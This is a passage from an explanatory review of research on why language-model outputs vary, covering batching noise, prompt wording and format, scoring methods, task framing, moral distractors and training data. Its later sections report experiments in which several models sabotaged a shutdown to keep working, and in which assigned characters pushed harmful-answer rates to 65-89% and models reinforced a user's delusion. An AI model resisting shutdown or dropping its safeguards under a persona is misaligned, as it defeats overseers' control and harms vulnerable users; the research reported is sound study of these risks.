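The scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, so the pattern comes from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With two possible tokens at temperature 1, a small change in the gap between their scores changes the first token's probability, p, by roughly p × (1 − p) times that amount. If the gap grows by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises to about 0.525, but a probability of 0.99 only to about 0.991.

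Under greedy decoding, noise can change which token is chosen only if the top two scores are closer together than the noise can shift them. A token with a mid-range probability therefore isn't necessarily at risk. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the next has 0.25, noise may move both noticeably without changing which is ahead.

Such swaps are rare. *MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched greedy runs with a repeatable reference on five models and three sets of mathematics and coding problems. Batching changed the token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps, counting only those before the texts diverged. In the four ordinary models, the replacement was always one of the top three candidates. The fifth, a reasoning model, sometimes switched to tokens much further down the list. Even a low rate adds up over a long answer. If every step had an independent 0.5% chance of a swap,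 about 92% of 500-token answers would change somewhere. Gond and colleagues found less variation than that, with more than half of the requests in their tests needing no correction.

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured the gap between the top two tokens' scores when batching changed a model's choice. In one small model running in a 16-bit format more precise than BF16, batching changed 62 tokens in 32,640 steps. The top two scores were less than 0.05 apart each time, so the leading token was at most 5% more likely than the runner-up. In BF16 the noise was eight times as large. When they fine-tuned a related model on school mathematics problems and ran it in BF16, the median gap where a token changed was 0.125. The largest was 0.5, which made the leading token about 1.6 times as likely as the second.

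The refund assistant's two leading scores, 2.5 and 1.35, are 1.15 apart. This gap is wider than any at which the researchers saw a swap, so the noise behind those swaps would still leave the assistant looking up the order first. By the same reasoning, a model that strongly favours refusing a request will almost certainly refuse it however busy the server is. But if noise flips a near-tie early in an answer, the model can follow a different line of reasoning to a different conclusion. A strong preference therefore withstands noise only if it holds on every line of reasoning the model might follow.

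Greedy decoding doesn't guarantee identical answers, so anyone using it to compare two prompts still needs to rerun each prompt to see how much its answers vary from run to run.

### Why fixing the seed doesn't help

A sampling seed fixes the random draws, but the noise changes the probabilities they are compared with. At temperature 1, the refund assistant looks up the order if the draw is below 0.637 and escalates the case if it is slightly above. If the seed produces a draw of 0.640, the assistant escalates. But if a different batch size raises the probability of a lookup to 0.645, the same draw makes it look up the order.

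With sampling switched on, the chosen token can therefore change even when no two tokens are nearly tied. The random draw only has to fall close to the boundary between two tokens, and a shift of 0.008 in that boundary changes the choice for about 0.8% of draws. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes tests that fit this explanation. OpenAI's service was sent thousands of requests with fixed seeds, and the answers still diverged occasionally, mostly at a small number of token positions.

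People who run a model on their own machines can fix the seed and use batch-invariant software. Customers of a commercial service usually control only the seed, and Hydari and Iqbal note that some providers promise only a best effort at repeatability even when the seed is fixed.

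## The wording and format of the prompt

A language model may respond differently depending on whether a customer writes "refund order please", "Please refund my order" or "plese refund order", although a human agent would treat all three the same way. The model calculates its probabilities from the exact tokens in the prompt, which differ between these messages.

For the first message, the toy support assistant's weights produced the numbers 1.0 and 0.5, which gave "look up order" a score of 2.5. Another wording might produce 0.9 and 0.6, for a score of 2.4. Training on many phrasings of similar requests tends to bring such scores closer together, but the calculation doesn't guarantee that they will be equal.

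Changing a prompt's punctuation or layout, or reordering the options in a multiple-choice question, also keeps its meaning. Giving the model a different role or task changes what the prompt asks for, so it is a separate matter. Most experiments on wording use questions with known correct answers because these make a changed answer easy to detect.

### How a change of wording spreads through a model

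A model processes its prompt in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers called a *hidden state*, and the model uses the last hidden state to compute the scores for the next token. The toy assistant's hidden state has only two numbers, 1.0 and 0.5.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, compared the hidden states of prompts that mean the same thing. When two hidden states are close together, calculus gives an approximate limit on how far the logarithm of a token's probability can differ between the prompts:

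difference in log-probability ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the hidden states

The gradient measures how quickly the log-probability changes as the hidden state changes. If the layers brought prompts with the same meaning closer together, the distance and the limit would both shrink toward zero.

The researchers gave Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, questions from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice questions on school science. The distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank across the layers, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. In contrast, an image classifier they trained for comparison moved pictures of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models don't group equivalent prompts, and so have to learn each phrasing separately.

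The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A high limit allows large differences between outputs but doesn't guarantee them, and the approximation may be poor at a distance of 70.

A second experiment tested the idea more directly. The researchers ran one wording of a prompt through part of a model, replaced its hidden state with the one from another wording, and ran the remaining layers. In Qwen1.5-4B, the log-probability of the correct answer originally differed by 2.49 on average between wordings, a factor of about 12 in probability. Swapping the hidden state a quarter of the way through the model reduced the difference to 1.66, swapping it halfway reduced it to 1.06, and swapping it three-quarters of the way through reduced it to 0.73, a factor of about 2. So the hidden state carries the effect of the wording to the output. But a later swap leaves fewer layers in which differences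 can reappear, so a model that did group prompts by meaning would probably show the same pattern.

Liu and Chu also found that, among small edits, typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by changes to spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then synonyms. Their explanation is that a typing error breaks a word into different tokens, while a synonym leaves most of the prompt's tokens unchanged. The synonym edits replaced only one to three words, so a paraphrase that rewrites the whole sentence might move the hidden state further than a typing error.

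### Template against question

Testers usually put each question inside a *template*, which is fixed text such as "Please answer the following question". Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests. They used an analysis of variance to measure how much of the variation in the correct answer's score was associated with the template and how much with the question. The template accounted for more of the variation than the question did in nine of their eleven models.

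All eleven models were small, the largest having 4 billion weights, and most were old. They were three sizes of GPT-2 (from 2019), three of Pythia, three of Qwen1.5 and two of Llama 3.2. The two exceptions were the small and medium versions of GPT-2.

The choice of templates may also have inflated the template's share. Some of the 12 templates end with "Answer:", some stop after the last option, and three include an instruction to reply with A, B, C or D. A letter is a likely next token after "Answer:", but after the last option a line break may be just as likely. The template therefore strongly affects whether the next token is a letter, while the question mostly affects which letter it is.

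A prompt template can account for most of the variance in a model's scores without changing its answers, so its share of the variance doesn't measure how often it changes an answer. Suppose the correct letters for two multiple-choice questions score 10 and 11 under a template ending in "Answer:", and 4 and 5 under a template that stops after the last option. The template accounts for 97% of the variance in these four scores, but if it moves the scores of all four letters in each question by the same amount, the model still picks the same letter.

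### The 2023 experiments on format

The best-known evidence that format matters comes from *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023). They wrote rules that generate many versions of a template without changing its words. The rules vary the capitalisation of labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation and spacing around them, and the numbering of any options. The researchers tested these formats on 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with one or five solved examples in each prompt, and called the gap in accuracy between the best and worst format the *spread*.

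With ten random formats per task, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The paper's headline figure is a spread of 76 points for Llama 2 13B, but a larger search over 320 formats found a spread of 87.6 points for Llama 2 70B. The same search on GPT-3.5 found a median of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.2.

One task was to sort passages by whether they involved a stereotype about gender, profession, race or religion. Accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. Random guessing among four labels would get about 25%, so uncertainty alone doesn't explain the lower score. The model could have given nearly every passage the same, rarely correct label.

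These maximums don't measure the effect of a typical change of format. A spread is the gap between the best format and the worst, so it can only grow as researchers try more formats. Sclar and colleagues also changed a single feature at a time, such as one separator. Accuracy changed by at least 5 points in 11% of cases when they scored the model by which valid answer it gave the highest probability, and in 24% when they checked whether its text began with the expected answer.

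They also found no reliably good format. When either Llama 2 13B or Llama 2 70B beat the other by at least two points under one format, the order reversed by at least two points under another format about 14% of the time. This is a problem for anyone who compares two models using a single format.

### When the scoring creates the difference

*ProSA* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how scoring can go wrong. A question asked when a physical model would be least helpful, and the correct option was "D. displaying data". InternLM2-7B-Chat replied, "A physical model would be least helpful for the purpose of displaying data." The reply is correct but doesn't give the option's letter. A simple program that looked for the first standalone capital letter would record the opening "A" as option A and mark the reply wrong.

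If a different template led the model to write "D. displaying data", the same program would mark that correct. The tester would then conclude that the template had changed the model's answer, although it had changed only the phrasing.

Another common method, picking the answer letter with the highest probability, has a similar weakness. If the model is likely to begin with a full sentence, all four letters may have low probabilities, and the most probable one may not match the option the sentence would name.

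In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) measured how much difference the scoring method makes. They tested seven models, including GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion weights, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. They scored the answers with the usual automatic rules where these existed, and also had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct one.

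The two scoring methods differed most for Google's Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge. When answers were scored by letter probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25%, no better than guessing, to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points across templates. When a language model judged the answers, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The two methods gave similar results on mathematics problems, where the automatic rules already counted equivalent expressions as the same.

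Some sensitivity remained under the better scoring. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the standard deviations on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.4 to 1.1 points across the seven models. Judges can also add variation. Gemini's standard deviation was 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini graded its answers, but 2.0 points when Gemini graded them itself.

The models' rankings also became steadier. Hua and colleagues calculated the average correlation between the rankings under different templates, where 1 means the order never changes. For the four open-weight models on ARC-Challenge, it rose from 0.30 to 0.92. On GPQA Diamond, a much harder science test, it rose from 0.15 to only 0.50.

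Even with better scoring, the original problem remains for some users. If a company's software reads only the letter, a correct sentence without a letter still fails for that company. Hua and colleagues also did not repeat the 2023 experiments, so their results don't show how much of the 76-point gap came from scoring.

### Stable averages, unstable answers

For each of the six benchmarks, Hua and colleagues also had people grade one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Overall, 73% of questions had the same mark under every template. The other 27% were right under at least one template and wrong under another, although the researchers present the results as evidence of stability. The share with the same mark throughout was 88% on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, and 52% on GPQA Diamond.

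Some of those changes may not come from the templates, because greedy answers can vary even when the prompt stays the same. If each answer had an independent 2% chance of differing from the usual one, about 22% of questions would show at least one change in 12 answers. The real figure would probably be lower, because noise mostly affects questions where the model's top choices are nearly tied.

The same uncertainty affects the results of *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which reworded the question itself and tested 13 models with greedy decoding. Average accuracy usually moved by 0 to 5 points. But for up to 23% of questions, the mark on the original wording differed from the mark on most of the wordings, and up to 47% of questions had conflicting marks across the wordings. On the factual tests, some of these conflicts were between a wrong answer and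 no attempt to answer.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, all 13 models scored lower on average across different wordings of the problems than on the original wording, by 3.3 to 6.4 points. This may be because the models had seen the original problems in training, or because some paraphrases were harder to follow. GPT-4.1 fell from 94.0% to 89.7%, but its majority answer across the wordings was correct for 93.6% of problems, so most of its extra errors were on isolated wordings of problems it usually solved.

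### Rewording compared with resampling

*Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), published by the same group in October 2026, compares rewording a question with rerunning it unchanged. Four models (GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4o, Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B) answered 150 questions from SimpleQA, 102 from TruthfulQA, which covers common misconceptions, and 150 from GSM8K. Each question had seven equivalent wordings, and each model answered every wording five times at a temperature of 0.7.

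This allowed the researchers to compare, under identical settings, how often two answers to the same wording disagree with how often answers to two different wordings do. Two answers disagree when one is right and the other is wrong. Across four models and three tests, answers to different wordings disagreed more often in 11 of the 12 comparisons. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on SimpleQA, where the model got only about 1% of questions right, so its answers could rarely disagree.

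For Qwen3 8B on TruthfulQA, two sampled answers to the same wording disagreed 6.6% of the time, and answers to two different wordings disagreed 17.2% of the time. The second rate includes the effects of both sampling and wording. When answers are marked right or wrong, the chance of disagreement is proportional to the variance, so dividing 6.6 by 17.2 gives the share of variation due to sampling. That share was about 38% of the variation in this model's marks on a given question, and wording accounted for the other 62%. The researchers chose to highlight this example. A higher temperature would give sampling a larger share.

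Faulty paraphrases are unlikely to explain the gap. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, two other models checked that the meaning was unchanged, and another program checked that each version implied the other. Human annotators agreed with the result on 98% of the TruthfulQA pairs they examined. If 2% of the paraphrases were faulty and always changed the mark, they would add about 4 points of disagreement, less than half of the 10.6-point gap.

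The researchers also tested greedy decoding, where repeated runs of the same wording disagreed in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases, while different wordings disagreed in up to 16.4%. This comparison is less direct, because the repeated runs came from only three models and a separate sample of questions. On GSM8K, a limit of 256 tokens per answer may also have increased the disagreement between repeats. When they later reran all their GSM8K wordings on four models, 1.2% to 2.3% of the marks changed.

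Asking a question in five different wordings, instead of sampling one wording five times, raised the chance of at least one correct answer by 1.1 to 9.7 points and lowered the chance that all five were correct by 0.5 to 11.3 points. A tester who only resamples one prompt will therefore overestimate how reliable the model is for users who phrase the question in their own ways, and will miss some questions that the model can answer when they are worded differently.

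### How far the findings conflict

The October results and *Flaw or Artifact?* conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Hua and colleagues changed only the template, while Faghih and colleagues reworded the question. Hua and colleagues also mainly measured average accuracy, which can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong. The October study found stable rankings too, with its models in almost the same order whether ranked by accuracy on the original wording or by average accuracy across all the wordings.

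Hua and colleagues claim that sensitivity to prompts may come mostly from how testers score answers. They are right that poor scoring can explain very large swings in average accuracy. It can't explain the October results in the same way, because that study used several language models to judge the open-ended answers and a program that recognises equivalent expressions to mark the mathematics. The claim therefore holds much better for averages than for individual answers.

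### Where wording matters most

Wording has the most influence when the model has no strong preference. Zhuo and colleagues gave three models 12 templates for each question in CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. The average probability of the model's top choice was highest on questions whose marks stayed the same across the templates. This is consistent with greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so a small shift in probabilities can change the answer when the top options are close. Zhuo and colleagues also cite Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, who found that models are sensitive to the order of the options.

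Letting a model reason before it answers often makes it less sensitive to wording. The October study compared six sizes of Qwen3 with thinking mode off and on. The table gives the average percentage of questions the models answered correctly under every wording tried.

| Test | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.5 | 78.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 65.7 | 77.2 |
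| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 13.7 | 23.9 |
| BFCL (use of software tools) | 51.4 | 55.2 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 51.6 | 40.6 |

The drop on MMLU was much larger than the 3-point drop in ordinary accuracy. These figures come from single greedy runs, so some of the inconsistency in both columns is noise.

Wording can also affect the quality of open-ended answers. Zhuo and colleagues reworded requests from two collections and had GPT-4 score five models' answers from 0 to 1. On AlpacaEval, where most requests are simple, rewording changed a model's score by 0.01 to 0.04 on average, while switching between Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B changed the score by 0.17. On the harder requests of Arena Hard, rewording changed the score by 0.25 to 0.27 and switching models changed it by 0.28. At face value, rewording a hard request mattered almost as much as moving to a model nearly nine times the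 size. But the researchers don't report how much the scores changed when the same model answered the same wording twice, and inconsistent grading would raise the figures for both rewording and switching models.

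## The role, task and situation set by the prompt

A support assistant should handle a refund request the same way even if the customer misspells it, because the customer still wants the same thing. But if the developer adds a line to the prompt saying that this customer has claimed twelve refunds this month, the situation has changed, and the assistant should probably escalate the case.

This makes experiments on content harder to interpret than experiments on wording, because someone has to judge whether the change should have made a difference. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested models on 2,939 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Surface edits changed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range for repeating the same question unchanged (4% to 13%). Retelling the events from another point of view changed 24.3%.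 This looks like a failure if only the events matter, but a careful reader might also judge a first-person account differently, because people describing their own quarrels tend to leave things out.

### The same question inside different tasks

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) is the largest test of this kind. It had five models choose between two options more than 1.2 million times in total. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each question appeared either by itself (the neutral frame) or as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a script for a vlog (a video diary). One line before the question named the task, and another after the options told the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens before choosing A or B.

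The researchers used writing tasks because these don't include an instruction to be somebody else. The vlog task comes close, though, since the model has to speak in the first person as the user.

The first experiment compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were matters of taste, such as which country has better "vibes" or cooler people. The other two, which country is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy, were more factual. Each model answered every question about every pair of countries 20 times in each order. For each model, question and pair of frames, the researchers used a Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to check whether the two frames ranked the countries differently. The test compares how often each country beats each other country in the two frames and pools the evidence over all 105 pairs.

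Across five models, six questions and ten pairs of frames, 37% of the 300 comparisons were statistically significant, while chance alone would produce about 5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive, with 33 of its 60 comparisons significant, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15.

The researchers also tried paraphrases and different temperatures on Llama 3.3 70B. Changing the task gave a significant result in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), paraphrasing in 3 of 30 (10%) and temperature in 8 of 150 (5%). The temperature result is what chance would produce, and the paraphrasing result isn't clearly higher. These counts show how often the researchers detected a difference, but not how large it was.

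The gap in average rank between the countries of the Global North (seven richer countries, including France and Japan) and the Global South (the other eight) moved between frames by an average of 1.9 places on the questions of taste and 0.4 on the factual questions. Relative to their own averages across the frames, all five models leaned towards the South in the vlog frame and towards the North in the neutral one. An audit that asks only bare questions would therefore tend to overstate how much a model favours the North.

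Some of these shifts can't be appropriate responses to the task. A country's life expectancy is the same in a Reddit post as in a school essay, but Claude's life expectancy rankings differed significantly in six of the ten pairs of frames.

### Exchange rates between outcomes

The second experiment used 50 outcomes, such as averting a death in a particular region, receiving a million dollars, saving 100 elephants or stopping an AI system's shutdown. The researchers used the model's choices in each frame to fit a utility for every outcome, a number that is higher the more often the model prefers that outcome. They set "no change" at zero.

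The overall order was very stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two frames. World events such as nuclear war moved by 1.4 places on average, compared with 2.9 for human lives and 3.1 for animals. Even so, an average of 61% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two frames. Seven of the outcomes were preventing one death in a particular world region. Claude ranked preventing an AI from modifying itself above six of these in the school-essay frame, two in the vlog frame and none in the other three frames.

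Dividing one outcome's utility by another's gives an exchange rate, for example between lives in two regions. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five frames was 2.47 times the lowest. This figure is the average of the models' medians, which ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude. Rates in two frames typically differed by a smaller factor, 1.55, because the 2.47 compares the two most extreme of the five.

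Exchange rates are also unstable when a utility is close to zero. If an outcome's utility falls from 0.2 to 0.1, every exchange rate measured against it doubles, although the model's choices may have barely changed. This probably explains some of the most extreme shifts, which exceeded 38-fold for the top 5% of pairs in the average model. The tests of paraphrasing and temperature covered only the country questions, so it isn't clear how much of the 2.47 would appear without a change of task.

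A human ghostwriter would also express different opinions in a tabloid column and a school essay without changing their mind. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in its guess about what the user wants written. Their results do show that a preference measured in one task may not predict a model's choice in another, which matters to developers whichever explanation is right.

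### Ranking models by their traits

In a smaller exploratory experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had nine models write 2,500 texts each in the five frames. They scored the texts for six emotions and five personality traits, and ranked the models on each. They used *Kendall's W* to measure how well the rankings agreed across frames. It is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when there is no agreement.

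If three models rank 1, 2, 3 under one frame and 1, 3, 2 under another, their rank totals are 2, 5 and 5. The squared distances of these totals from their average of 4 add up to 6. Identical rankings would give totals of 2, 4 and 6, with squared distances adding up to 8, so W is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

The average W in the experiment was 0.66, which for five rankings means an average correlation of about 0.58 between pairs. Unrelated rankings would give a W of about 0.2, so the order of the models partly carried over from one frame to another. But the models' scores were very close, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points, and tiny changes can reorder scores that are nearly tied. The low concordance is therefore weak evidence that any model's character changed much.

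### Details that should not matter

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, added details meant to be irrelevant to the question. They took the idea from psychology experiments in which people seemed more helpful near a pleasant smell and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Their 60 distractors were 30 short stories and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant. One pleasant story describes a quiet Saturday breakfast, and an unpleasant one describes a foul-smelling drunk man grabbing "your" sleeve at a train station.

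The main test put each story before a short moral scenario, joined the two with the word "Later", and asked the model which of two actions it would take. For scenarios with a clear right answer, the table shows the average probability that the model chose the action that followed a moral rule, such as not deceiving anyone.

| Model | No story (%) | Pleasant story (%) | Neutral story (%) | Unpleasant story (%) |
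|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 95.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2 | 74.7 | 75.7 | 66.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 86.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 98.8 |

The paper's main claim, that distractors can shift moral judgements by over 30%, is based on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model with 3 billion weights. GPT-4.1's judgements shifted by about one point.

Most of Llama's drop also has little to do with mood, since even the pleasant stories lowered its score by more than 21 points on average. The stories may have made its answers depend less on the question. The researchers ran each scenario with the options in both orders, so a model that always picked the same letter would score 50%, and a model whose answers depended only partly on the question would move towards 50%. Qwen3 4B gives better evidence that mood has an effect, because only the unpleasant stories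 lowered its score. In scenarios without a clear right answer, unpleasant stories changed every model's score by less than 5 points.

Unpleasant stories didn't always make the models harsher. When Qwen3 4B judged 500 everyday actions, the stories raised the probability of "It's wrong" from 12% to 33%. But on 250 longer Reddit dilemmas, unpleasant stories lowered the probability of blaming the poster from 49% to 12%. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it, to 23% and 22%.

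Images had effects similar to those of stories, but much weaker. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it increased the effect for Gemma and Llama. Letting the models reason first reduced the effect without removing it. One piece of reasoning from Qwen3 4B included the possibility that the user might be in a bad mood after the experience in the story. The prompt describes what happened to "you" and then asks what "you" would do, so the model may have been predicting how a person would behave after a bad morning. If so, the story was relevant to the question as the model interpreted it. Shaw and colleagues accept that moral irrelevance is partly subjective.

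Larger models also seem consistent on simple factual questions. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) asked 20 such questions three ways: neutrally, with a promised reward, and with a threat of punishment. Leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely contradicted themselves across the three versions.

### When two instructions conflict

A tendency to resist being switched off is one of the most widely discussed dispositions in AI safety. Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of mathematics problems and interrupted them with a notice that the machine was about to shut down. Some models sabotaged the shutdown and carried on. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), they tested thirteen models, and three of the most capable (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted in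 88% to 95% of runs. The paper adds that resisting caused no significant harm in this task.

The models had instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and couldn't follow both. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda varied the instructions in a similar set-up and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times in each condition.

| What the instructions said | Runs in which Gemini complied at once (%) |
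|---|---|
| Nothing about shutdown in advance | 7 |
| A shutdown notice may come, and the model must comply | 84 |
| Complying with shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100 |
| The same, and the model will be wiped and replaced | 100 |
| Shut down only after the problems are finished | 100 |

The researchers counted anything except immediate compliance as a failure, including attempts by Gemini to save its work, so the first figure of 93% is not its rate of sabotage. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every run under the last three conditions, with 500 runs each. A thousand runs without a failure rule out failure rates above about 0.3% for those exact instructions, but are weak evidence about other instructions.

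Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that unclear instructions explain the resistance better than a drive to survive. In the second condition, Gemini's written reasoning in 89% of the failed runs included the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the puzzle. One of the researchers compared the situation to an escape room, where a player told that taking a key will end the game may assume the real task is to get around that rule.

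Palisade's follow-up was less reassuring, because clearer instructions reduced resistance but didn't eliminate it. In Google DeepMind's set-up, Palisade's clarified prompts also worked less well than DeepMind's own. Both groups therefore found that the wording of the priority matters a great deal. They draw different conclusions, and Schlatter and colleagues hold that resistance may be hard to eliminate in some systems and situations.

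Readers of the DeepMind post raised two further objections. One was that the instructions in the second condition weren't very ambiguous, since they told the model to comply, yet it still failed to comply at once in 16% of runs. The other was that a system with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it. On this view, an explicit order can override that reason in one case without removing it, and developers can't write an order for every case. One of the researchers replied that a goal set by the prompt is much less worrying than one the model carries from one situation to the next, since the same prompt can also set limits on it.

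The experiments indicate that these models tend to keep working on an assigned task, sometimes despite an instruction to stop, unless the prompt clearly ranks the instruction above the task. The experiments do not establish a general disposition to resist shutdown. The models may still have a weak preference for staying on, because the effect of the instructions is large enough that it could hide one.

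### Assigned characters

A developer can also tell a model to play a character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this can affect safety in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. The models gave harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time when asked harmful questions directly. When the prompt first assigned a character likely to comply with such requests, the rate rose to between 65% and 89%.

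The researchers also looked for a sign of this change inside the models. They wrote prompts for 275 roles, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and had each model answer 240 questions in each role under five prompts. They kept the answers in which the model really played the role, and averaged its hidden states over the words of those answers to get a typical hidden state for each role. They did the same for the model's default character, the helpful assistant.

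The *Assistant Axis* is the default character's average hidden state minus the average for all the fully played roles. The program finds where an answer lies along the axis by multiplying each number in the answer's hidden state by the matching number in the axis and adding the results. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with averages of (3, 2) for the default character and (1, 1) for the roles. The axis would be (2, 1). The default character's average would score 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8, and the roles' average would score 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 3. An answer with the hidden state (2, 2) would score 6, which is closer to the default character's score than to the roles'.

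The researchers chose this definition after finding that the default assistant character sat near one end of the direction in which the roles differed most. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were near the same end, and ghosts, bards and tricksters were near the other. The axis lies fairly close to that direction. A similar direction already exists in a base model.

To check that the position affects behaviour, the researchers changed the hidden states directly while leaving the weights and prompt alone. When they pushed Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and prompted it to act as a debugger, it called itself Alex Carter, an experienced software developer. Without the push, it had called itself Qwen, a language model. In another test, whenever a hidden state fell below a set minimum on the axis, the program moved it back up to that minimum. This cut harmful answers to the character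 prompts by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of ability.

A role's distance from the default assistant only partly predicts how often it gives harmful answers. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Across the roles, the correlation between position and the rate of harmful answers was 0.39 to 0.52, so position accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in that rate. Answers near the assistant's end were very rarely harmful.

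### How a conversation moves a model

Lu and colleagues used the same measurement to track three models through long conversations in which nobody assigned them a role. Three other models played users with invented backgrounds, in 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. All three tested models stayed close to their default character when helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI.

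The model tended to be low on the axis when users pressed it to reflect on its own workings, demanded that it describe its experiences, asked for writing in a particular voice, or shared painful feelings. It stayed near its default when they asked technical questions, requested practical instructions or gave it small editing jobs.

Some of this movement may be appropriate, since a distressed person may not want a model that sounds like a consultant. But in one simulated conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that they were uncovering a new kind of mind, even after the user said their family was worried. In another, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind. When the researchers replayed these conversations while enforcing the minimum position, Qwen no longer reinforced the delusion and Llama recognised the user's distress.

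The simulated users may not behave like real ones. The three models were much less capable than the best of their time, and none reasoned before answering, so newer systems may drift less or differently.

The model's position on the axis depends mainly on what the user has just written. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. A long conversation therefore has its effect largely by leading the user to write different things, rather than by moving the model a little further at each turn, as the word "drift" suggests.

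Ordinary requests can also bring a model back to the assistant role. In one conversation, the opening message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and Qwen began answering unethical questions. The user then asked for several ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. Qwen's position returned to the assistant's range, and when the user next asked how to get a fake passport, it refused in half the runs.

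## What training data changes in behaviour

Suppose the refund assistant denies more requests than its developer wants, and its training examples include thousands of chats with very strict shop staff. Those chats may be the cause. To check, the developer can train a second model without them, keep everything else the same, and compare how often the two models deny refunds on the same prompts.

Keeping everything else the same takes care. If the developer only deletes the chats, the second model also gets less training, so other text should replace them. The two models may also differ by chance, because changing the training seed alone can change behaviour. Careful researchers therefore train several models on each set of data, which they can often afford for fine-tuning but rarely for pretraining.

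### Exchanging data between two models

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used this method in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* to study cognitive biases, systematic errors of judgement that psychologists first documented in people. One is the framing effect, where a treatment with a 90% survival rate sounds better than one with a 10% death rate.

The researchers started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B. The usual assistant versions of these models are fine-tuned on different *instruction data*, meaning collections of requests with good answers. OLMo's assistant uses Tulu-2, which consists of conversations, and T5's uses Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in a question-and-answer format. The researchers fine-tuned each pretrained model on each collection separately, using three training seeds per combination, which produced 12 models.

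Models fine-tuned on Tulu-2 should have similar biases if the biases come from the instruction data, even when the pretrained models differ, while the OLMo models should have similar biases if these come from the pretrained model, even when the instruction data differs.

The researchers scored 32 biases from −1 to 1. They asked each question with and without the element that triggers the bias, and a positive score means the element shifted answers in the direction typical of people. The table shows the average scores over three seeds for the framing effect and loss aversion (the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains).

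| Pretrained model | Instruction data | Framing effect | Loss aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Tulu-2 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| OLMo | Flan | 0.47 | −0.09 |
| T5 | Tulu-2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.11 | −0.02 |

The framing effect depends on the pretrained model, and all six OLMo models scored higher on it than all six T5 models. Loss aversion depends on the instruction data, and all six Tulu-2 models scored higher on it than all six Flan models, although the gap was tiny. The second split could be luck, because even if the instruction data made no difference, there would be about a 7% chance of such a complete split on at least one of 32 independent biases.

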